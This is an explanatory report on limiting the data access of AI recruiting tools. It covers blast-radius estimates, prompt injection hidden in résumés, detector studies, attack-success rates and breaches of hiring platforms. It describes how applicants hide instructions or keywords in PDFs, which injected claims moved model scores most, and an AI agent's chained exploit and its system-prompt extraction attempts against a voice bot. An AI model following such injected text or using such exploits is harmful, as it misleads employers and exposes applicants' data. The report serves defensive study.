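# Least-privilege design for AI tools in recruiting: limiting data access and measuring blast radius

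## AI tools in hiring and the access they hold

Employers use software built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, for much of the clerical work of recruiting. A summariser condenses or scores résumés, a scheduler arranges interviews by email and calendar, and a note-taking bot records interviews and writes them up. These tools connect to the applicant tracking system (ATS), the software in which an employer keeps applications, notes, scores and hiring stages. They read text from strangers, and they often have access to every applicant's record, staff calendars and email. Least-privilege design limits each tool's access to what its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. A tool's blast radius is the most that someone could read, change or send by taking control of it, so it measures how well its access has been limited.

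The calculations below use an invented employer, called the example firm. Its applicant tracking system (ATS) holds 60,000 applicant records. It has 40 open roles with 75 applicants each, so 3,000 people, or 5% of the database, are currently being considered. The other 57,000 records belong to past applicants. The firm has 1,500 staff calendars and records 300 interviews a month.

### From résumé to offer

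Suppose a woman applies for one of the 40 roles. She uploads a résumé and answers a few questions on a web form, and the ATS creates a record for her. The summariser reads the résumé and the job description, then writes a paragraph, perhaps with a score, into her record. The recruiter reads 75 summaries, opens some of the résumés and moves a few people forward. Anyone who can alter a summary at this point can therefore affect who gets an interview.

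The scheduler starts when the recruiter moves the candidate to the interview stage. It fetches her email address from the ATS, looks for gaps in the interviewers' calendars, emails her possible times, reads her reply and creates the calendar event with a video link. The note-taking bot listens to the interview call, then produces a transcript, a summary and often a draft of the scorecard, the form on which an interviewer rates a candidate. Some vendors' note-takers do more. The one from Ashby, which sells an all-in-one recruiting platform, also records debriefs (the meetings at which interviewers compare impressions) and adds a chat assistant for questions about the interview. Interviewers can open the recording, transcript and summary from the candidate's profile, according to Ashby's *AI Notetaker Post-interview*.

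When the firm makes her an offer, the three tools have no work left to do for her, but they can all still reach her record unless somebody has withdrawn their access. Security engineers call this standing access, which is permission that stays valid whether or not the tool is in use.

The table shows what the example firm's tools can access if the firm installs them with broad, convenient settings. An outbound channel is any way a tool can send data out or change what other people see.

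| Tool | Reads | Writes | Who wrote the text it reads | Outbound channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Résumés, cover letters, form answers, job descriptions; through its key, other records in the ATS | Summaries and scores in the applicant's record | Applicants; the firm's own recruiters | The shared ATS record; web links inside a summary |
| Scheduler | Applicants' emails, contact details and hiring stages; staff calendars | Emails, calendar events, interview entries in the ATS | Applicants; staff; anyone who can send an employee an invitation | Email; calendar invitations; video and web links |
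| Note-taking bot | Speech and shared screens on calls; calendar entries; the applicant's record | Recordings, transcripts, summaries, draft scorecards | Applicants; interviewers; anyone else on the call | The shared ATS record; sharing links to recordings; calendar events, if it may edit them |

Of the tools in the table, the scheduler can receive text from the widest range of people. In many firms, anyone who knows an employee's email address can send that employee a calendar invitation, so the scheduler may read text from people who never applied for a job.

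### Keys, tokens and scopes

A program uses a credential to access an applicant tracking system (ATS) or a calendar. An API key is a long secret string that typically works until somebody revokes it. A token serves the same purpose, but a login service issues it after a person approves the connection, and it usually expires and needs renewal. Both carry scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar events". Anyone who steals a key or token can use it to do whatever its scopes allow.

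The note-taking vendor Metaview can connect to Greenhouse, a widely used ATS, in two ways. In the older method, an administrator creates a key and checks its permissions against Metaview's list, which separates those the core integration requires from those only optional features need. In the newer method, a Greenhouse Site Admin approves the connection once, and Metaview then receives and renews its tokens automatically. This removes a key that people might paste into an email, but it also keeps the connection live when there are no interviews, such as over a weekend.

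Hiring tools tend to request much broader permissions than individual tasks require. Metaview's *Connecting Google Calendar* lists permission to view and edit events on every calendar the user can access. Workday's *Google Calendar Interview Integration Permissions* includes the right to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Google Drive files. Workday explains that the integration stores interview attachments there, shares them with the interview team and removes them when the interview moves. That is a genuine need, but the permission also covers every other file in the Drive. Ashby invites security teams to weigh each integration against their own risk tolerance, and tells them that it requests "the minimum access necessary to provide full functionality", which is still a good deal more than booking one interview requires.

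A scope also doesn't specify whose authority the tool is using. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) distinguishes authority that a user delegates to an agent (an AI system that chooses and carries out actions with software tools) from authority that an organisation issues to the agent's own identity, often called a service account. If the scheduler runs with a recruiting coordinator's permissions, it can do whatever she can, including work unrelated to scheduling, and the logs may show her name against its actions. A service account makes the tool's actions easier to identify in the logs and lets the firm set permissions to fit the tool. But someone has to set them, and an account that serves 40 roles at once will probably get access to all of them.

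A valid credential does not show that a request is authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether that party may do a particular thing for a particular person. When a scheduling tool's key opens a calendar, the calendar service has confirmed the key but not that any recruiter wanted the calendar opened.

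### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A model's context window holds all the text it works from when it produces an answer or takes an action. In a hiring tool, this includes the vendor's instructions, the job description, the résumé, and anything the model has fetched, all of which it receives as one continuous text. Prompt injection is text in the context window that changes what the model does against its operator's wishes. An attacker can type this text directly into the system, but the form that matters most for hiring is indirect injection, where the attacker puts the text in a document, email or web page that the system will later process.

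*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of indirect prompt injection in recruiting. A tool is told to score whether a CV meets the requirements, but the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. In SQL injection, a similar problem in older software, text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Engineers solved that with queries that keep commands and data apart, so the database never treats data as a command. David C argues that LLMs allow no equivalent separation, because a model only ever predicts the next fragment from all the text so far. Training the model and marking the untrusted text can make an attack harder, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will stop such attacks completely.

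He suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

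Hardy traced the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence over the directory, and having no way to keep them apart. The company first added a command that let the compiler switch between the two, which helped until some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, objects that each identify a file and authorise writing to it, so that a file name supplied by a user does not grant access by itself. Developers of a résumé summariser have the same choice. The ATS can give the summariser a single résumé, or it can give it a key to the database and an applicant's number, so that changing the number opens a different person's record.

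A model is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler because confusion is part of how it works. David C therefore recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. He also cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An applicant at the example firm may submit an application and suggest interview times, but may not read another applicant's file or browse 1,500 calendars. A summariser with a key to the whole ATS therefore breaks the rule. The scheduler does too, and it would have to be rebuilt to comply, because most of its job is looking through calendars while reading applicants' email.

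### Least privilege, and why a model makes it harder

Least-privilege design follows a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that programs and users should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways in which privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. A companion principle makes no access the default, so designers must justify each permission, and a mistake tends to cause a refusal that somebody notices.

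*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) gives an example that fits recruiting closely. An airline's reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but he cannot print a list of all passengers. Greenhouse's *CalendarHero (previously Zoom.ai) integration* sets out the permissions a scheduling tool receives in the applicant tracking system. The integration's API key can create and delete interviews and add notes to candidates, which a scheduler plausibly needs, but it can also list candidates. At a firm with 60,000 candidate records, a tool limited like the reservation agent could book a candidate's interview from her name but could not page through the other 59,999 records.

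Least privilege is manageable for ordinary software because the software's behaviour is fixed before anyone runs it. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. A developer builds an app for a set purpose and declares its permissions at installation, and anyone can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has only a task in plain language and works out its steps as it goes. If a user asks it to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, the right policy covers only that page and its comment box, but nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy should change again, when text from strangers is already in the agent's context window.

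Builders cannot list an agent's actions in advance, so they grant enough access for anything it might try. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site that hosts code, through a broad token. Summarising the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools. The token supplies about 40, of which 16 can write, across every project the user can reach. Builders could instead start with narrow access and have the agent ask a person for each extension, but frequent requests wear people down. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Builders also cannot count on the model to avoid unnecessarily powerful tools when it has many to choose from. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

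These arguments concern general-purpose agents, though, and are much weaker for hiring tools. For each application, a summariser reads a résumé and a job description and writes a summary. The firm can list all its actions beforehand, as the phone app's developer does, so a broad key here reflects convenience or a product that bundles many features. Some vendors do sell such bundles. The assistant in Mega HR's *Connect Greenhouse to Mega* screens applicants, writes to them, books interviews and summarises conversations, and the vendor promotes it as a "full-access teammate" inside the ATS. Limiting access is difficult for a product like that, though it may be getting easier. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), organisations settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task, whereas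 an agent's task arrives as text from which software can compute a permission set. The paper's evaluation supports the feasibility of this approach, but obstacles to deployment remain.

### Blast radius, and who counts as untrusted

An AI hiring tool can be manipulated, when its model follows injected text, or compromised, when an attacker controls its key, its code or its supplier. Blast radius covers both, but each needs its own estimate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as what one mistake or compromise can reach before something has to authorise a further step, and derives it from the credentials, network routes and tools within the agent's reach. In its example, one credential gave access to both a live database and the recovery data. Telling the agent in its prompt to leave something alone does not reduce the blast radius, because the forbidden call still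 works.

It helps to estimate the blast radius at three levels. The session radius is what one run of the tool can reach, the credential radius is what a thief can reach with one stolen key, and the supplier radius covers the tool's vendor and all its customers. Suppose the example firm's summariser holds a key to the whole ATS, so the credential radius is 60,000 records. If the firm's own code fetches each résumé and the model sees only that one, the session radius is a single record. But if the model can make any call the key allows, one manipulated run can reach all 60,000 records, and the session radius equals the credential radius. The section "How to measure blast radius" gives the formulas.

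Such estimates treat applicants as untrusted authors by default because applicants control the text they submit. Almost all applicants are honest, but some résumés do carry hidden instructions, and "Hidden text in résumés and how well it is caught" covers how many. If one in a thousand of the example firm's 3,000 live applications contained an attempt at manipulation, the summariser would process three of them, and the firm could not know beforehand which ones.

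## Hidden text in résumés and how well it is caught

The largest count of manipulated résumés comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, which first removed names and contact details. About 1% contained text hidden from human readers. Most of that text was lists of skills, and fewer than one in ten of the manipulated résumés contained instructions for the model.

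### One file, two texts

A PDF specifies the font, size, colour and position of each run of characters. A parser, which extracts the text for the ATS or a model, collects the characters and mostly ignores their appearance. White text on a white page is therefore invisible to the recruiter but reaches the summariser as ordinary words. One-point type has the same effect, as does text placed beyond the edge of the page, behind another element or in a layer that viewers do not display. An applicant can do all of this with a common PDF editor and needs to know only that the employer probably uses software to process résumés.

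### How many résumés carry it

The study used two datasets. The detector flagged 993 (1.19%) of 83,277 résumés from hireEZ's applicant-matching product, covering July 2024 to November 2025. It flagged 1,037 (0.91%) of 113,405 résumés from several employers' ATSs, covering July 2019 to December 2025.

In the ATS data, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The rate in the matching data also fell, from around 1.5% to 1.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence of applicants' motives. In the Duke University article *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) reports that "the numbers rose sevenfold" between July 2024 and November 2025. That must refer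 to the count of manipulated résumés, since the rate fell over the same months while the product handled many more applications.

Some applicants were hiding text in 2019, before employers commonly screened with LLMs, because it could also fool keyword searches. Hidden professional content, which Zhang and colleagues call data injection, made up 90.5% of the flagged résumés in the matching data and 95.7% in the ATS data. Skills were the most common, but applicants also hid invented experience, certificates and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants are probably sensible to hide this content rather than commands, because many systems sort a résumé into fields and match keywords before a model judges anything. A hidden skill can end up in the skills field, while a command gets discarded.

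The remaining résumés, about 140 or 0.07% of the whole study, contained explicit instructions, known as instruction injection. At that rate, the example firm would have about two among its 3,000 live applications. Around 60% of the injected résumés in the study combined several known tricks, and none used the seemingly nonsensical strings that researchers produce by automatically optimising text against a particular model.

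Hidden instructions matter far more than hidden keywords for data access. A hidden list of skills may win someone an interview, but it gives a summariser no reason to open another applicant's record, whereas an instruction might. The study's examples are all attempts to get a better assessment, and its threat model covers only applicants with that goal. Someone who wants the firm's applicant data needs to submit only one application, so how often ordinary job seekers hide text is a poor guide to that threat.

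### Two detectors built for résumés

Zhang and colleagues' first detector, the Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD), begins with ordinary code that runs four checks on each piece of text in the PDF:

- Is the type smaller than 4 points?
- Is its colour almost the same as the background's?
- Do the pixels in that part of the page hardly vary in brightness?
- Does visible ink cover less than 1.5% of the area?

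A résumé that passes all four checks counts as clean. About 2% fail at least one, and HCD sends only the suspicious excerpts from these to a language model (GPT-5 in the study), which classifies each excerpt as an attempt to manipulate screening or a formatting accident. The process takes 1.35 seconds per résumé on average and costs about $0.0001.

The second detector, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA), turns each page into an image and extracts the text separately. A model that can read images then looks for extracted words that are missing from the images and judges whether someone hid them deliberately. VDA doesn't need a rule for each hiding technique, so it may catch new ones. But it takes 24.82 seconds and costs $0.0134 per résumé, and it sometimes timed out on documents longer than 20 pages.

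Both detectors returned a result for 62,029 résumés, and the researchers then checked samples by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed as manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Weighted by group size, these checks give a precision (the share of flagged résumés that are real cases) of 86.1% for HCD and 92.7% for VDA. But of the roughly 724 real cases that at least one detector caught, HCD caught about 94% and VDA about 77%. HCD's false alarms were typically decorative text, watermark fragments and unusual headers, while VDA's often came from the model labeling visible text as hidden.

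Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a conservative lower bound, but the evidence for that is thin. About one in seven of HCD's flags was wrong, which would lower the 1.19% to about 1.0%. But finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 résumés, twice as many as the two detectors flagged between them. The true rate could be somewhat below 1% or well above it.

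At the example firm, HCD would screen all 3,000 live applications in a little over an hour for about 30 cents. It would flag about 38, including about five false alarms. VDA would cost about $40 and take 21 hours if it handled the applications one at a time, so cost is little reason to skip either. According to Kingery, Tianlong Chen, one of the study's authors, said that some people may have used templates that already contained hidden text. A recruiter should therefore look at a flagged résumé and perhaps ask the applicant about it, because automatic rejection would punish some people who did nothing wrong.

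### Why general detectors miss hidden keywords

Employers can also use general-purpose detectors, which look for injected text in any kind of document. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which were confirmed cases. PromptGuard, a classifier trained on known attacks, found 5 of the 100. PromptArmor, which prompts a capable model to check whether the text contains an injection, found 7. About half of their alarms were false.

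DataSentinel, a model trained to be especially sensitive to injected instructions, found 87, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Its precision was 0.9%, slightly worse than picking résumés at random.

PromptGuard and PromptArmor look for text that reads like a command, but a hidden list of programming languages reads like any other. Its colour or size shows that it was hidden, and that formatting is lost when the parser extracts the text. If the 100 cases had the same mix as the matching data, only nine or ten contained instructions, so the five to seven found may be most of what these detectors were built to catch.

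The comparison shows that a vendor that claims to "scan for prompt injection" may catch only a small part of the hidden text that applicants use. It doesn't show how much better HCD and VDA are, because the 100 confirmed cases were ones that both had already flagged.

### What hidden text does to a score

The hireEZ study did not test whether hidden text changed candidates' chances. It had no data on hiring outcomes and deliberately avoided experiments on live systems. Two laboratory experiments partly address this question, though neither used the newest models.

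Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, asked models to rate applicants as no match, a potential match or a strong match, using 150 pairs of real job postings and LinkedIn profiles. They inserted four kinds of text at four places in the profile and counted an attack as successful if the rating rose by at least one level. The table gives the success rate, in per cent, for five of the twelve configurations they tested, averaged over the four places.

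| Model and setting | Instruction to the model | Hidden invented experience | Hidden keywords | False change to the job's requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3 | 97.1 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6 | 40.0 | 6.6 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1 | 19.2 | 8.3 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0 | 28.9 | 13.5 | 33.0 |

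Hidden keywords, the trick applicants use most, were the least effective against nearly every model. Falsely claiming that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements usually worked best. A model's behavior could also vary greatly with how long its settings let it reason, and a vendor might choose minimal reasoning to save money without telling its customers.

These success rates should be read with caution because résumé scoring is unstable even without an attack. Three models that rated the same 463 pairs agreed on only 20.7% of them, and one accepted 80.3% of applicants where another accepted 19.9%. Three human annotators did not agree much either. The 19 pairs that all three annotators rejected provide a clearer test. The models rated 5.3% of these as at least a potential match without an attack and 42.2% with one. The sample is small, but the increase is too big to be noise.

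Mu and colleagues then tried two defences. One was a line in the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The other, called FIDS, was extra training on general text that taught a model to notice and report instructions that didn't belong. On average, the prompt line reduced attack success by 10.1 percentage points, FIDS by 15.4 and the two together by 26.3. The prompt line did almost nothing against false job requirements, which still worked 80.7% of the time. With both defences, these attacks worked 41.1% of the time.

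The defences also hurt honest applicants. The model accepted 46.2% of unmanipulated profiles without them and 26.8% with both. For a role with 75 honest applicants, that would mean about 20 getting through instead of 35.

In the second experiment, models ranked applicants against each other. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 pools of ten invented résumés for an IT support job. Some résumés contained one extra sentence that added no qualifications and either praised the candidate or told the model to rank the candidate first.

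When all ten candidates were equally experienced and one had the sentence of praise, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up in 86.2% of rounds, by about four places on average. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 7.4% of rounds, but in 59.7% when the sentence was an instruction. Differences in experience only partly protected the ranking. In mixed pools, where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, DeepSeek-V3.2 still moved a less experienced candidate with the instruction up by 6.5 places on average.

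The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 it had almost disappeared once about 80% of the résumés contained the sentence, because those candidates were all competing for the same top places. This is little reassurance to employers, because manipulation works best when it is rare, and at the rates hireEZ saw, a pool of 75 applicants would contain fewer than one résumé with hidden text on average. Ranking also puts many applicants in one context window, and "Why combining data in one context enlarges the damage" gives the risk by batch size.

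### How often current models follow injected text

Newer models resist injected text much better, at least in their developers' tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanied the model's release in July 2026. On a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed, summarising another outlet's report, describes the benchmark as 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interface use. Anthropic developed it with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

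Gray Swan has since launched its own tracker, which covers newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models were close behind Gemini. Open-weight models like Nemotron, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, generally did worse. A hiring vendor might well choose one to cut costs or keep applicants' data in-house, so an employer should ask which model a tool uses.

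Attack success rates also depend on how the developer ran the test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. In VentureBeat's account of the Opus 4.6 system card, every attack failed in a tightly constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards, the extra protections that the developer runs around the model. VentureBeat reports that safeguards made a much bigger difference for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, cutting successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.5%. A hiring tool built on the same model may or may not have them.

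These benchmarks mostly test whether an agent will take an action its user didn't ask for, not how it scores résumés. That is the right test for a scheduler that can send email, but a summariser under attack may only have to write a favourable paragraph about a candidate, which doesn't look harmful. Mu and colleagues suggest that this is why GPT-5 did so badly in their experiment, since its safety training focused on whether the output itself was harmful. The explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for GPT-5 Mini doing far better when it reasoned for longer. Still, an employer can't assume that a 2% rate on an agent benchmark will carry over to résumé scores.

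### Attackers who adapt

Developers' scores also depend on which attacks they try. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that its latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests no longer revealed weaknesses. In response, OpenAI trained a model to invent new attacks and used them to strengthen its other models. That should help, but outsiders look for new attacks too. The security company PromptArmor (unrelated to the detector of the same name) says in *FrontierBreach* that its tailored attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

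Filters have the same problem, because an attacker who knows what a filter looks for can word the text differently. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested filters on 104 synthetic documents. They removed invisible text, cleaned up disguised characters and deleted phrases that looked like instructions, yet 16.7% of the attacks still worked. Barach then placed the résumé between markers and told the model to treat everything inside them as data. This stopped every attack, but the model was simulated by a program written to ignore anything between the markers. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued that real models offer no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which markers of this kind gave only limited protection, and research in which determined attackers got past models specially trained to ignore injected instructions.

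Encouragingly, Barach found that every attack that got past the filters was in visible text. An applicant who wants to evade the software may therefore have to use text that a recruiter could see. But this only helps if someone opens the résumé, and a recruiter who works from summaries opens only some of them. A data thief applying under a false name also has little to lose if a recruiter notices.

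Filters are still worth running. HCD takes few resources, catches the crude attempts that make up most of the problem, and gives a recruiter something specific to look at. A well-trained model makes a successful attack much less likely. But neither is guaranteed to stop every injected instruction, and an attacker can keep trying. The example firm has 40 open roles, so one person could send 15 different résumés without applying for the same job twice. If the benchmark figures carried over to hiring, at least one of the 15 would succeed about 2% of the time against Opus 5 and 20% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

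Access limits would not stop a résumé from inflating its own score. Zhang and colleagues point out that restricting a model's actions does little when the attack only changes what the model writes, so protecting the score still depends on filters, training and recruiters who read the résumés. Access limits do control how much else the attacker gets. At the example firm, the attacker could get either nothing beyond their own résumé or the whole ATS, depending on the summariser's access.

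## What breaches of hiring platforms exposed

Security researchers got into two AI hiring platforms, McHire in June 2025 and Jack and Jill in March 2026, and criminals got into a third, Mercor, in March 2026. None of them did it by manipulating a model. The researchers tried that at McHire and at Jack and Jill without success, and got much further through ordinary flaws in the surrounding software. The incidents therefore help little in estimating how often injected text works against hiring tools. But the same permissions limit a manipulated model and a thief with a stolen key, so the incidents indicate how much access those permissions can give in practice.

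Reports of a breach often confuse the data an intruder could have read with the data they did read or copy. At McHire, the usual figures are 64 million records reachable and five read or copied. Blast radius concerns the reachable data, which an employer can work out before an attack. How much an intruder reads or copies depends on what they want and how soon somebody notices, and it can be established only as far as logs, leaked samples or the intruder's own account allow. A firm without good logs may never learn it.

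### McHire

McHire is a recruiting platform used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees, according to *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh by the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry. Its chatbot, Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, collects applicants' contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Carroll and Curry looked into McHire after seeing complaints on Reddit that the bot gave nonsensical answers. They applied for a job and tried to inject instructions into the chat, but Olivia seemed able to give only preset replies.

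They then found a login page for restaurant owners, with a small link for Paradox staff. Typing "123456" as both the username and the password made them administrators of a test restaurant. Its only employees were Paradox staff, so this access showed how the software worked but exposed no real applicant's data.

Carroll and Curry found the second flaw when they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and watched what their browser requested as they opened the application. The request identified the applicant by a number, about 64,185,742 in their case. When they lowered the number, they received a stranger's contact details. Programmers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR): the server checks that a user has logged in but not that the user may see the record they ask for. A summariser that takes an applicant's number and fetches the record with a key to the whole ATS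 would have the same weakness.

Paradox said in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019 and that it should have shut the account down. It had tightened its password rules in the meantime but never changed this password, and its penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, had missed the flaw in the interface. That flaw was probably a bigger problem than the account because, as ian.sh points out, anyone with a McHire account, such as a restaurant manager, could have retrieved the same data without guessing a password.

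For each applicant, the interface returned a name, email address, phone number, home address and everything the person had entered on the forms. It also returned a token that would let anyone log in to the applicants' side of the site as that person. An intruder could have read the applicant's chats and presumably answered in their name.

The figure of 64 million appears to come from the researchers' own applicant number, and nobody has published a count of the people behind it. Paradox said that most of the records were chat interactions with no link to a candidate and no personal information. If so, fewer than about 32 million records held any, and the number of people is lower still because some will have applied more than once. Five of the seven records that the researchers opened contained personal data, which is more than Paradox's description would suggest. But if exactly half of all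 records did, a random seven would include five or more about 23% of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether Paradox is right. Either way, the flaw exposed the data of a very large number of people.

The researchers viewed only five records with personal data, which belonged to applicants in the United States and included names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Paradox was confident that nobody else had used the test account, but that does not fully answer the researchers' point, since somebody could have exploited the flaw from a different account. According to Communications of the ACM, McDonald's also called the effect limited because the researchers had viewed so few records, and said it had told Paradox to fix the problem immediately.

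The server could have prevented most of this exposure by checking that each applicant had applied to the account's own restaurant. Carroll and Curry would then have seen only the test restaurant's applications. Closing the account in 2019 would have kept them out, but it would not have stopped a dishonest franchisee from viewing other restaurants' applications. At the example firm, a login for one role would reach 75 applicants with such a check and 60,000 without it.

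A criminal who finds the same type of flaw has no reason to stop at seven records. TechRadar's *HackerOne says employees hit by data breach* describes an attack on Navia, which manages employee benefits for more than 10,000 US employers. In late 2025 and early 2026, an intruder accessed the data of almost 2.7 million people because Navia's system lacked a check on access to individual records. HackerOne, a security company and Navia customer, learned only in March that the intruder had the Social Security numbers and other details of 287 of its employees. Navia is not a hiring platform, but its breach shows what could have happened at Paradox if researchers had not found the flaw first.

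Paradox stressed that the incident involved one client, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported a separate problem that involved several. In late June 2025, malware on the personal device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam stole hundreds of passwords, most of them weak and reused. At one point the developer had used the same seven-digit password for Paradox accounts belonging to Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi. The malware also stole his password for Paradox's central login service and a cookie for staying logged in that was set to expire in December 2025.

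Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked and that most were on the device only because the developer had moved them from an old password manager. A login service can also reject a cookie before it expires. Krebs on Security did not report that anyone had used these credentials to enter a client's account, so the incident is evidence only of the most data an attacker could have reached. Still, one developer's laptop held credentials for several large employers. The only way those employers could have reduced that risk through their own settings was to give Paradox less data.

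### Jack and Jill

Jack and Jill is a London recruiting company with two AI voice agents. Jack coaches candidates through their job search, and Jill helps companies find people to hire. In CodeWall's *AI vs AI*, the security company CodeWall describes how its own AI agent took over a company account on the platform by combining four flaws:

- A tool for improving CVs would fetch any secure web address, including the platform's internal ones. The agent used it to read the documentation for the whole system and the settings of the login service.
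- Those settings revealed that a test mode was still on in the live service. It let the agent sign in without proving that it owned an email address.
- A function meant for new company users looked at the domain of the user's email address (the part after the @) and added the user to the matching company. It relied on the login having verified the address.
- The step that made a new user an administrator checked for a valid login but not for the right kind. A candidate's login was enough.

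The standing access here was the test mode, which developers needed but the live service did not. CodeWall rated each flaw as minor on its own, but rated the combination 9.8 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. It says the agent needed less than an hour, though its own timeline starts on 28 February and lists the takeover as confirmed on 5 March.

CodeWall ran the takeover against its own company's account. The agent could read colleagues' names, email addresses and roles, as well as the signed contract with Jack and Jill. It could also create, edit and delete job posts, and use the company's AI assistant, which had access to job and candidate information. CodeWall says the same method would have worked on any customer, and the client list included Anthropic, Stripe and Monzo. This is plausible because none of the four steps was specific to CodeWall's account, but CodeWall did not test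 it. CodeWall also did not show that a company administrator could reach all 49,000 candidates who had spoken to the platform's AI.

The agent also attacked Jack directly. The platform gave out credentials for its voice service without requiring a login, so the agent joined a call and spoke with a synthetic voice. Over 28 rounds it posed as a candidate, asked about Jack's tools, tried to build rapport and finally tried to extract the system's instructions. In one round it claimed to be Donald Trump, said he had just bought the company, and demanded all candidate and company data, which Jack declined to provide. Jack did tell a supposed journalist that it was a huge fan of his, but CodeWall says the model detected the injection attempts and disclosed nothing.

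Jack's resistance is encouraging, but even if each attempt had a one in ten chance of succeeding, 28 failures in a row could still happen by luck. CodeWall also doesn't say whether Jack could look up other candidates. If it couldn't, an attacker would have gained little even if the model had given in. The missing role check gave a stranger administrator rights without having to manipulate the model. An employer that asked this vendor only how well its model resists manipulation would have been reassured and missed the larger problem.

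The only data shown to have been taken was CodeWall's own. CodeWall reported the flaws to Jack and Jill's chief executive on 5 March and says the company issued a patch within an hour. The account is specific enough to be credible, but CodeWall is the only source for it. The firm also had a reason to make the attack sound dramatic, because it sells automated security testing and ended its post by inviting customers to get in touch.

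Narrower access could have stopped the takeover at several points. Turning off test mode would have denied the agent a login under a company's domain. A role check would have denied it administrator rights. The platform could also have withheld all rights from new users until an existing administrator approved them, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of no access by default. Blocking the CV tool from internal addresses would have helped less, because it would only have hidden the other three flaws.

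### Mercor

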